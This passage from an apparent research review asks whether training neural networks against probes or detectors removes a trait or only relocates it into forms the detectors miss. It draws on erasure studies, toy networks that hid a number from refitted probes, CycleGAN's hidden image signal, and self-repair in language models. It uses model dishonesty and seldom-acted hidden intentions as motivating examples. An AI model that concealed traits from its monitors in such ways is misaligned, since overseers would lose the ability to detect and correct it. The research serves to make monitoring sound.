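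The adversary's accuracy stayed near chance and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the finished network's activations. With the same architecture and tweets as the adversary, it reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the earlier training. Without any adversary, the figure was 64.5%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the adversary's accuracy always ended near 50%, while new classifiers reached 56.0% to 63.1%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of up to five adversaries helped in some cases, but none removed the attribute completely. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn its main task.

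The training removed some of the information about race, since the new classifier's advantage over guessing fell from 14.5 percentage points to 6. But the adversary's score overstated the success, and the new classifier revealed this without being a stronger kind of detector. A likely reason is that the adversary had to learn from a network that changed at every step, whereas the new classifier learned from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg did not test whether the network used the remaining information. It would have been of little use, because they had balanced the tweets so that race did not predict sentiment. The experiment is therefore evidence that a detector used in training can give a misleading score, but not that a useful trait moved to a form that is harder to detect.

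In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase gender from stored word vectors using nonlinear kernels, formulas that let a linear classifier work on an expanded set of features. A quadratic kernel, for example, adds products of features, such as a·b. For each kernel, they edited the vectors to stop a classifier with that kernel from telling male-biased words from female-biased ones.

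| Classifier | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|
| Same kernel as the erasure | 49–75% on average, depending on the kernel |
| Polynomial kernel with different settings | 98% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97% |
| Linear | 54–65% |

Before the erasure, every kernel had given an accuracy above 99%. The erasure also protected against linear classifiers, but the small neural network recovered gender equally well whichever kernel was used for the erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this happens because linear erasure in a kernel's expanded feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space, and other classifiers can combine the same features in other ways.

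*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still called the general task of erasing a concept "largely an open problem". *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an eraser that guarantees complete removal, but only if the possible activations form a finite set with a known distribution. That distribution is hard to estimate from few examples.

In 2026, Akbari and colleagues tested erasure methods on versions of BERT fine-tuned for three tasks. The best earlier methods left race or gender 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Akbari and colleagues' method reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to about chance, with some loss of task accuracy. That loss varied between models, and was mild for activations from a DeepSeek model when task labels guided the erasure. The researchers conclude that the loss depends partly on how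 a particular model stores the attribute, and does not necessarily reflect an unavoidable link between attribute and task. The same may hold for traits that developers want to train away. If so, two models that behave alike could lose different amounts of performance when a trait is removed.

On BERT's activations, Simai and colleagues' method reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, close to the 54% that comes from always guessing the larger group, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at only 56% to 61%. Simai and colleagues also used a stronger test than much earlier work. They trained a network with five hidden layers three times and reported its best result, because a weaker probe would have made the erasure look more complete. They prove that no detector can recover the attribute if the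 erased activations are fully independent of it, but training on a finite sample can't ensure that independence, and their measured result covers only the classifiers they tried.

### Why a trait in use cannot hide from every detector

Let h be all the activations that the later layers receive, and g(h) the output they compute from h. Suppose a rule q guesses the trait from the output with 80% accuracy. Then a detector that runs the later layers on h and applies q to the result is also right 80% of the time. This detector computes q(g(h)), and its only input is h.

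The same argument works for usable information. Let Q be a family of rules for guessing the trait from the output, and let V be a family of detectors that contains q(g(h)) for every q in Q. If both families allow the same constant guesses, then

I_V(h → Z) ≥ I_Q(g(h) → Z)

The activations hold at least as much usable information for V as the output holds for Q. Belrose and colleagues point out that if no detector in a family beats a constant guess, the network can't use the trait either, provided the family is expressive enough compared with the network. A trait that shows in the output can therefore be hidden only from detectors that are weaker than the rest of the network or read less of it.

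The bound covers only what the output reveals about the trait. For example, a model might answer yes-or-no questions with t·s, where t is the truth as the model represents it (+1 or −1) and s is +1 when the model is honest and −1 when it lies. If t is random, the answer alone gives no information about s. To recover s, a detector must also have t and multiply the answer by it. When researchers know the truth, this amounts to checking the model's answers. When they don't, the detector has to read t from the activations too, which takes slightly more computation than the later layers perform.

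The bound is also weak for traits that rarely affect the output. Suppose a trait is present half the time, but the output reveals whether it is present in only one case in a thousand. The output gives no clue in the other 999 cases, so the bound guarantees a detector with an accuracy of only 50.05%. A model could carry an intention that it would act on only in unusual circumstances, and we could infer almost nothing from the bound about whether ordinary conversations reveal it.

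Probing inside the later layers can reveal a trait that a probe on their input misses. The closer the activations are to the output, the fewer layers remain to decode the trait, so any encoding the network still uses there must be simpler. In the product example, a linear probe on a and b fails, but a linear probe on the two neurons that combine them recovers z perfectly. Probing later layers does not always work, because in the four-token example the network uses z without ever computing it as a separate number.

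### Why the detector may be hard to find

The bound shows that a suitable detector exists, but researchers still have to find it. The later layers compute an output without labeling the trait, so researchers need examples in which they already know whether the trait is present to learn which rule the detector should apply. These labels are easy to get for an attribute such as the gender of a biography's subject. For dishonesty, researchers can instruct a model to lie and label the results, but a detector trained on instructed lies may miss lies that the model tells without being instructed to.

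More powerful detectors also need more labels. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in an estimate of usable information. The limit is looser for families of detectors that can easily fit random labels, and halving it typically takes four times as many examples. Llama-2-13B, one of the models discussed in the LessWrong post on XORs, has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe on them has 5,120 weights, while a probe that also includes every product of two different activations has about 13 million more. The post's linear probes were trained on only about 2,400 labelled statements.

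Even with enough labels, training may fail to find a working detector. If z is the product of ten numbers, any nine of them carry no information about z, so finding nine doesn't make the detector more accurate, and training gets no signal of progress. Belrose and colleagues note that in the worst case a network could encode a trait cryptographically, making it impractical to decode from the activations alone. But if the network uses the trait, its weights contain whatever is needed to decode it, and researchers can run the network as often as they like. They still have to work out which part of the computation does the decoding.

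The detector also has to read everything that the later layers can read. In a language model, a trait may be missing from the last token at layer 20, but attention at layer 21 may copy it there from another token. When Simai and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text, they edited the activations after the final layer because later attention to unedited tokens partly undoes an earlier change. A probe on a single token and layer can likewise miss a trait held in other tokens. Reading every token avoids this but multiplies the number of inputs, and so the number of labels needed.

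Some of these difficulties also apply to the network. To hide a trait in a product of ten numbers and still use it, training would have to find both the encoding and the layers that decode it, again with little reward for partial progress. Decoding also takes up capacity that the network could use for its task. A stronger detector therefore makes it harder to relocate the trait, even if it can't rule relocation out. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient descent would learn to get around a linear constraint by storing a trait nonlinearly. Experiments on a toy residual network have since shown that it can, and experiments with refitted probes have put language models under similar pressure.

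## Small networks with a known trait

Researchers can tell more easily whether a trait is gone from a small network trained on an artificial task than from a language model. They choose the small network's trait, know its value on every example, and can often calculate how well the network could perform without it. With a language model, they seldom have an independent record of what the model represents as true, so they can't easily tell whether dishonesty is gone when a probe stops detecting it.

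### What a toy experiment needs

The trait must have a known true value, ideally a number that the designers generate themselves. The detector must run automatically, because training may need its score thousands of times. The designers also need a way to measure, independently of the detector, whether the network still uses the trait. They must know whether the task can be solved without the trait, and preferably be able to add or remove such a solution. If there is none, a network that still does the task well must have kept the trait, so the experiment can show how the trait becomes harder to detect, but not how often training would remove it if the network could do the task without it.

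A network's use of a trait is easy to mismeasure. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studies a four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that predicts sequences of three symbols. A process with three hidden states produces the symbols. The best possible predictor has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. The researchers can calculate these three probabilities, called the belief state, exactly for every sequence.

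An ordinary least-squares probe read the belief state almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009. But when the researchers shifted the activations along the probe's directions to represent a different belief, the network's predictions barely changed, and their error against the correct predictions for the new belief was 0.21. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, read the belief state about 40 times less accurately, but shifting the activations along its directions brought the predictions very close to the correct ones, with an error of 0.002.

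The reason lies in how least squares sets the weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = c / (v + r)

where c is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, v is their variance, and r is zero for ordinary least squares and positive for the second probe. Suppose the network uses a direction with v = 10 and c = 3, and ignores one that hardly varies, with v = 0.000001 and c = 0.00001. Ordinary least squares gives the first a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that the network ignores. With r = 0.01, the weights become 0.3 and 0.001.

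Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in the language model Llama-2-7B, using probes for a person's birth year. They replaced the model's activation for one person along the probe's direction with its activation for another, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The second probe roughly halved the error. If developers used such a least-squares probe to penalise a network during training, the network might satisfy the penalty with small shifts along directions that its later layers ignore, leaving the trait unchanged.

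### A number that the network must use

In 2026, a researcher built a toy network to test whether training can hide a trait from linear probes while the network still uses it. The network has 12 blocks of 16 neurons each. As in a language model, every block reads from a residual stream, here made up of 64 numbers, and adds its output back to that stream. Unlike a language model, the network has no attention, normalisation or sequence of tokens.

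The network receives 32 features and a number t, and has to limit each feature to the range from −t to t. If t is 0.4, a feature of 0.3 stays the same and a feature of 0.9 becomes 0.4. The number t represents the trait, such as how deceptive a model intends to be, and the features represent other information that the model handles differently depending on the trait.

The sizes matter because they force the network to keep t for a while. Two neurons are enough to limit one feature:

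limited x = relu(x + t) − relu(x − t) − t

where relu turns negative numbers into zero. Handling all 32 features this way takes 64 neurons, or four blocks. The first two blocks have only 32 neurons between them, enough for 16 features, so the network has to pass t on to later blocks if it is to do the whole task well.

The researcher placed a logistic probe at layer 2, after those first two blocks, and trained it to classify t as above or below a cut-off. The network's loss combined its error on the task with a penalty for activations from which the probe could classify t. The penalty used each example's probe score (its signed distance from the probe's boundary), excluding the highest and lowest 5% of scores. The researcher refitted the probe every two training steps, so a single shift or rotation of the network's representation could not defeat it.

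After training, the researcher fitted new probes at layer 2 on an easier task, separating clearly low values of t from clearly high ones. A logistic probe reached an AUROC of only 0.62. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, also failed.

The network had nevertheless learned the task, with a mean squared error of about 0.007. A network that used t in the first two blocks and then dropped it could not get below about 0.02. We can roughly check this bound by hand if we assume that the features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and t between 0 and 1. Without t, the best guess for a feature of size u is its average limited value, and the expected squared error is u³/3 − u⁴/4. The average of this error over all sizes is 1/30, or about 0.033. If the first two blocks handle half the features perfectly and the network outputs the average for the rest,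 the error is half as large, about 0.017. The trained network's error was less than half of that, so it must have used t after layer 2.

Logistic probes also quickly recovered their accuracy in the layers after the penalised one, and the simpler probes became nearly perfect in later layers. In another test, the researcher kept t fixed at the input and, at layer 4, added the average difference between the activations for two values of t. The network's outputs changed as if t itself had changed. Information about t can reach layer 4 only through the residual stream, so it must pass through layer 2. The activations at layer 2 therefore contained t in a form that a linear probe could hardly read, and the later blocks decoded it. In the terms used earlier, this is relocation to a new encoding. The AUROC of 0.62 shows that some linear trace of t remained.

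Networks also learned to hide t when the researcher made them wider, probed a different layer, or changed the strength of the penalty within limits. This did not happen in every configuration, some configurations needed extra tuning, and the researcher regards these runs as preliminary. When networks were trained against probes at several layers, some networks trained against only one of those layers achieved a better combination of task performance and concealment. This would be expected if disguising t again for each probe uses up neurons that the task needs.

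The experiment's main limitation is that the network could not do its task without t, so under a strong enough penalty it could only hide t or fail. The result shows that gradient descent can find a non-linear encoding even when the probe is updated as the network trains, at least in a very small network. It does not show how often this would happen if a network could perform well without the trait. The researcher suggests testing this by giving the network another, harder way to solve the task.

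### Photographs hidden in maps

An earlier case arose by accident in CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examined a version in which one network turned aerial photographs into maps and a second turned maps into photographs. The first network was trained to produce maps that a third network, the discriminator, would classify as genuine, while the discriminator was trained to tell generated maps from genuine ones. The second network also had to reconstruct the original photograph from the generated map.

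These demands conflict because many different photographs correspond to the same map. An ordinary map does not show the colour of a roof or the exact position of a tree, so nobody could recover those details from it. If the trait is carrying such details through the map, the network cannot reconstruct the photograph exactly without the trait. The discriminator works like a refitted detector, since it penalises maps in which the details are visible enough to look wrong.

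The reconstructions were still almost perfect. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey there, yet the reconstruction had every dot in place. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the generated maps, they found faint variation in areas that had looked empty.

They then tested whether the second network depended on this variation. Adding random noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map, too faint to see, changed the reconstructions almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, ruined the reconstructions. Noise that varied only gradually across the map had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, fine-grained pattern, not in the visible streets and buildings.

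The researchers also edited a tree into a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. A toy experiment needs this kind of intervention because it changes the hidden information and confirms that the output changes to match.

The second network had adapted to the first. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the second network produce a chosen photograph. The blocks before and after the probe in the toy residual network must have adapted to each other in a similar way, because the earlier blocks' encoding is useless until the later blocks can decode it.

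CycleGAN's designers expected that requiring accurate reconstruction would make the visible map carry more meaning, but they did not penalise hidden detail, and the first network learned to meet the requirement by hiding details in the map. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel where that network could store the missing details openly, which would remove the reason for hiding them. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, a 2019 follow-up, reports the same kind of hidden signal in later image translators. It also reports two changes to training, similar to methods for making networks robust to small disturbances, that make hiding details less effective. These changes substantially reduced the signal and improved the translations.

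### A decision whose every step is known

Designers can also build a known trait into a larger network. For *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a researcher trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to use the word "surprise" or a variant of it when the user's details met a hidden condition. Each prompt listed invented facts about the user and asked for a short explanation of some topic. The condition was a decision tree:

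| User | Condition for "surprise" |
|---|---|
| Man, employed | Has a doctorate |
| Man, not employed | Is married |
| Woman, premium account | Has a secure connection |
| Woman, no premium account | Is not 45 years old |

The researcher knows the correct decision for each prompt and every step leading to it. The rule is deliberately a complicated decision tree, which a linear probe cannot work through by itself. If a probe predicts the decision almost perfectly, the model must have done most of the computation.

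Before any training, the best linear probe predicted the decision with 74% accuracy. Much of that accuracy could come from gender, which the model represents clearly and which alone gives about 65%, based on the frequencies in the data. After training on 100,000 examples, the model used the word correctly about 99% of the time, and probes from layer 13 onwards reached 100%.

The researcher then trained the model to give normal answers to everyone. About 200 examples almost eliminated the behaviour, but a newly fitted probe still predicted the decision with about 90% accuracy. After 10,000 examples, probe accuracy was 85%, still above the original 74%, so traces of the computation lasted much longer than the behaviour.

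It is less clear what 90% accuracy means, so the researcher considers the experiment mostly uninformative. The model may still have worked through the whole tree but less reliably, or it may have lost a branch. A model that computed three of the four rows exactly and always gave the more common answer in the fourth would be 89% to 93% accurate, depending on which row it lost. Probing for single facts and branches might have distinguished between these possibilities, but the results were messy, probably because the model already processed ages, genders and jobs for other purposes. The researcher concluded that meaningless features, such as random ID numbers, would have given a cleaner baseline.

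This training did not penalise the internal decision, and afterwards the decision no longer affected the word it used to control. The probe may have found an unused remnant rather than a trait that had moved. To test whether the trait moves, developers would have to penalise the model when a probe detects the decision, while still rewarding it for using the word correctly. The model could not then solve the task without the trait, because choosing the right users requires making the decision in some form.

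### A forbidden input, with and without an alternative

Researchers can test for one trait, the use of a forbidden input, without a probe by changing that input and seeing whether the output changes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, created images of 5 by 5 pixels in two classes. In the first class, the four corner pixels had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row had different colours from one another. In the second class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify the images perfectly using either the corners or those three top-row pixels alone.

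Without a penalty, a network with two hidden layers learned the corner rule every time. Ross and colleagues then trained the network to avoid using the corners. Their detector was the gradient of the network's output with respect to the corner pixels, which measures how much the output would change if those pixels changed slightly. They added the square of this gradient to the loss as a penalty. The network switched to the top-row rule and stayed accurate. At intermediate penalties, it used a mixture of both rules. Applying the penalty to about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, was enough to cause the switch, and 50 images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

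When the researchers penalised both rules, the network did no better than guessing. The toy residual network also had no alternative, but it kept its performance by hiding the trait. The type of detector may explain the difference. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to an input, which is closer to measuring use than detecting whether information is present at one layer. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers had raised the penalty a thousandfold for this last step, and a penalty that strong can stop a network from learning anything. The gradient is also an imperfect measure of use. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues showed in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me* that the measured importance of a sensitive input can fall in small networks whose outputs still depend on it.

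A second task from Ross and colleagues measures a network's reliance on a feature by its test accuracy instead of its gradient. They took pictures of handwritten digits and added a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these pictures scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on test images when there were no squares. Penalising the gradient at the squares overcame the problem. Since the shades in the test images were random, a network that still relied on them in a way the penalty did not detect would have continued to score poorly.

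The coloured images could better test whether the trait is removed or moves. In the version with a trait-free solution, the corner rule and the top-row rule both classify the training images correctly, and the designers train the network against a detector for the corner rule. They then test the network on images where the two rules give different classes. If its answers follow the top row, it has dropped the corner rule. If they still follow the corners but the detector finds nothing, the corner rule has moved to a form that the detector misses.

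In the version that can't be solved without the trait, the designers colour the top row at random, so only the corners reveal the class. A network that ignores the corners is right half the time. If a network scores 95% and the detector finds nothing, the network must be using the corners in a way the detector misses.

Designers could also test alternatives between these extremes. If the top-row rule held for only 90% of the training images, a network that switched from the corners to the top row would lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Repeating the training at 99%, 90%, 75% and so on would show how accurate the alternative has to be before networks switch to it instead of hiding their use of the corners. The experiment with the toy residual network could not show this.

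### Computing a value, and looking one up

A trait can also be that a network computes a particular intermediate value. Modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock), is a popular test because researchers have worked out in detail how small networks do it. Some networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the Clock algorithm. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly between the two algorithms, and networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

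A detector built to detect the sum of the angles could therefore find nothing after a network switches to the Pizza algorithm, even though the network still gives the same answers. The trait is gone if the designers defined it as adding angles, but it has only changed form if they defined it as computing the modular sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are low-level variants of one abstract procedure, which sorts numbers into approximate groups and combines the groupings to find the answer. Designers have to decide before training which computations count as equivalent, because afterwards they could describe the same network as a success or a failure.

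A program can also score how much a network looks up memorised answers instead of calculating them. The simplest test is to leave some questions out of the training data, since a network that only looks up answers will fail on them. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a finer measure on a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard of 48 by 48 squares. It splits the network's output into the part that follows the checkerboard and the remainder. If the first part alone gives good answers on new squares, the network has learned the rule. If the remainder alone gives good answers on the training squares, the network has memorised them. A network can do both, and the two scores show how much it does of each.

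A network can solve a checkerboard task without the trait by learning the rule. If the designers assigned the answers at random, there would be no rule to learn, and the network could only memorise them.

A network can stop memorising without being trained against a detector. In a process known as grokking, some networks first memorise their training examples and become accurate on new ones only much later. According to Barez and colleagues, the part of the network that calculates answers grows gradually while accuracy on new examples is still poor, and the network discards its memorising parts only near the end. A leading explanation is that weight decay, a general pressure towards small weights, favours calculating because it produces the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises the large weights that memorising needs rather than a sign of memorising, so making the memorised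 answers harder to detect would not reduce the penalty. The same explanation correctly predicted that a network that had learned to calculate could go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, since a short list of answers can be stored with smaller weights than a rule.

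## Functions that return after parts of a network are removed or restrained

A trait can move only if another part of the network can carry it. Researchers have studied this spare capacity without a detector, by damaging a network or restricting how it stores information and then checking what still works.

### Spreading a computation thinly

Edwards and Murray (1998), in *Towards Optimally Distributed Computation*, added terms to the training loss that limit the relative importance, or saliency, of the weights. A weight is salient if changing it slightly would greatly change the network's error. They wanted to spread computation "thinly and evenly" through the network so that it would survive faults and perform better on new data. Simulations on one artificial problem and one real task showed both benefits. The practical reason for this approach, according to Murray (1997), is that conventional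 training distributes computation badly, which leaves networks vulnerable to hardware errors.

A small example shows why such a penalty spreads computation. Suppose ten connections carry the same signal and their weights must sum to 1. The network could use one weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights (a simple stand-in for saliency), it is 1 for the single weight and 0.1 for the ten small ones together. The output is the same either way, but breaking one connection could remove the whole signal in the first network and only a tenth of it in the second.

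Adding noise during training can have the same effect. *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*, by Murray and Edwards, showed that adding noise to the weights during training amounts to adding penalty terms to the loss. The work was aimed at inaccurate analogue chips. In the example, a typical error of 10% in every weight shifts the output by 0.1 if it depends on one weight, but by only about 0.03 if it is split equally among ten, because independent errors partly cancel.

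A network can therefore keep a function while each part that carries it becomes less important. A detector that reads one of the ten connections would register a 90% drop. A linear probe that reads all ten could add them up and register no change, so spreading a function out hides it, on its own, only from detectors that read a few parts. Edwards and Murray penalised concentration directly, so their result doesn't show whether a penalty on a particular function would spread it out.

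### Readable neurons and less visible features

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation in 2022 was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features across shared neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their replacement, SoLU, is

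SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns a list of inputs into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest inputs most of the total. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size, and models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. But the LayerNorm also cancels one part of SoLU, the softmax's division of every neuron's value by the same number. That division therefore changes the activations that researchers inspect before the LayerNorm but not the model's output.

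Three of the researchers judged whether each neuron was interpretable by spending a minute or two reading text on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

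Elhage and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm let other features through by enlarging their small activations. In an informal check that was not blinded, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. They warn that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". A note added later casts further doubt on the readability test itself, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones, especially once developers optimise for strong activations that are readable.

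In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the writer Gwern called the result extremely concerning: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." Gwern asked whether all such methods reward networks for hiding their real computation, as CycleGAN hid photographs in maps. Gwern also suggested that research may favour methods too weak to expose their own failures, because those methods seem to make models readable without reducing performance. *Interpretability isn’t Free*, a post that quotes the comment, argues that making a model of fixed size readable should normally reduce its performance, because superposition helps the model. A reply suggests that readability might sometimes not reduce performance, for example if clearly separated modules help training to coordinate the parts of a model.

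Gwern's comment claims more than the experiment shows. The researchers did not penalise these models for containing a feature, and they compared separately trained models, so they did not observe any feature move. The LayerNorm may also have improved performance partly by making training easier, which was the original reason for adding it. Still, the recovery is consistent with the restriction hurting performance until the model had a way around it. Barez and colleagues conclude that restricting one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and they take this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for instance by training it with few non-zero weights.

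### Compensation without retraining

Some compensation happens immediately, without any training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how the other layers' contributions to the model's preferred answer changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and some of the small networks in late layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest for the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score.

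The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the recovery. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components and so favour networks that can work without them.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied smaller parts and more varied text by disabling single attention heads, the units that make up an attention module, in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the correct next token, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but it was partial and erratic, and it sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

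Much of this repair involves no backup. The LayerNorm before the model's output accounts for perhaps 30% of it. Disabling a head usually makes the total activations smaller, so the LayerNorm scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of that. Disabling the head lowers the score to 14.5, and scaling up by 2% raises it to 14.79, so the net loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Other repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If the head adds 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, disabling the head removes both effects, and the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair may be side effects of putting a model into a state that it never reaches in normal use.

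Follow-up studies in 2026 support the view that much of the compensation is already at work in the undamaged model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers set its strength λ to various values, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

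contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is a fixed number. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well. The study covers only one task, and the researchers selected neurons and directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

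Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found that in undamaged models from five of seven families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and reversed more when that layer had written more. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

Some parts of a network look like backups for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. Disabling them lowered the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Disabling all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from disabling each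 one separately.

A part can look inactive while still following a fixed rule. In the formula above, a neuron with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing while the signal is normal and 1 when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same naming task and found that seven fitted the formula, all of which opposed the main signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both processes can occur together. As ten heads in the model Pythia-410M were disabled one by one, backup heads contributed more and other heads stopped suppressing the answer. Cutting only the direct connections from the disabled heads to the backups did not produce the backup response, so the backups were probably also responding to changes elsewhere in the model.

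Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part of an undamaged model separately can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Developers who place detectors only on the parts that seem important could therefore miss the places where a trait might reappear. Gong and colleagues propose disabling the main parts first, then looking for parts whose importance grows. This method identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the undamaged model.

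### Concepts that return with retraining

Self-repair uses connections that the network already has, whereas retraining can build new ones. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the models on the same task. The table gives the F1 score, which reflects both missed names and false alarms and is 1 for perfect labelling.

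| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The concept came back in different parts of the network. In DistilBERT, layer 6 originally had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. One neuron in layer 5 had responded most strongly to words such as "1970" and "Bronze". After two passes of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight, "Bronze" was among them again. Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before, though the relationship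 was loose. In the larger GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly across the layers.

The removal was much less precise than the term "place-name neurons" implies. In DistilBERT, the score for all names fell by 96% and the score for place names by about 95%, so the model had lost the whole task. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the highest-ranked ones. The layer shares are also hard to interpret, because the ranking is relative and removing the highest-ranked neurons leaves fewer candidates in the layers that had most of them. The experiment is convincing evidence that half the neurons can relearn the task, but weaker evidence that one particular concept moved from layer 6 to layer 4. The quick recovery may mean that traces of the concept had survived, so researchers can use the speed of relearning to test for hidden traits.

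### From spare capacity to a penalty

These experiments give some evidence about how much relocating a trait would harm a network's performance. As described earlier, a penalty favours relocation if moving the trait barely harms the task and no trait-free solution is better. DistilBERT lost half its neurons and ended less than 0.01 below its original score. SoLU no longer reduced performance once the models had a LayerNorm. Both results suggest that relocation can do little harm, although labelling names is much simpler than, say, deceiving people consistently.

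These results don't show that a penalty based on a detector would cause a trait to move. Lo and colleagues retrained their models to label place names, which required recognising them, so training rewarded the concept's return and nothing penalised it. A detector that reads only layer 6 would create a similar situation, because the concept could return in layer 4 without being penalised, though a detector that reads every layer could penalise it there too.

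Existing backups could still make relocation easier for gradient descent to find, because strengthening a part that already performs some of the function is a smaller change than building a new one. Researchers could test this on the GPT-2 naming task by continuing to train the model to give the right name while penalising it whenever a detector that reads only the three main heads fires. They would then measure how much stronger the eight backup heads become. They would also need a comparison run without the penalty, because drift alone could strengthen the backups.

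## Language models trained by gradient against probes

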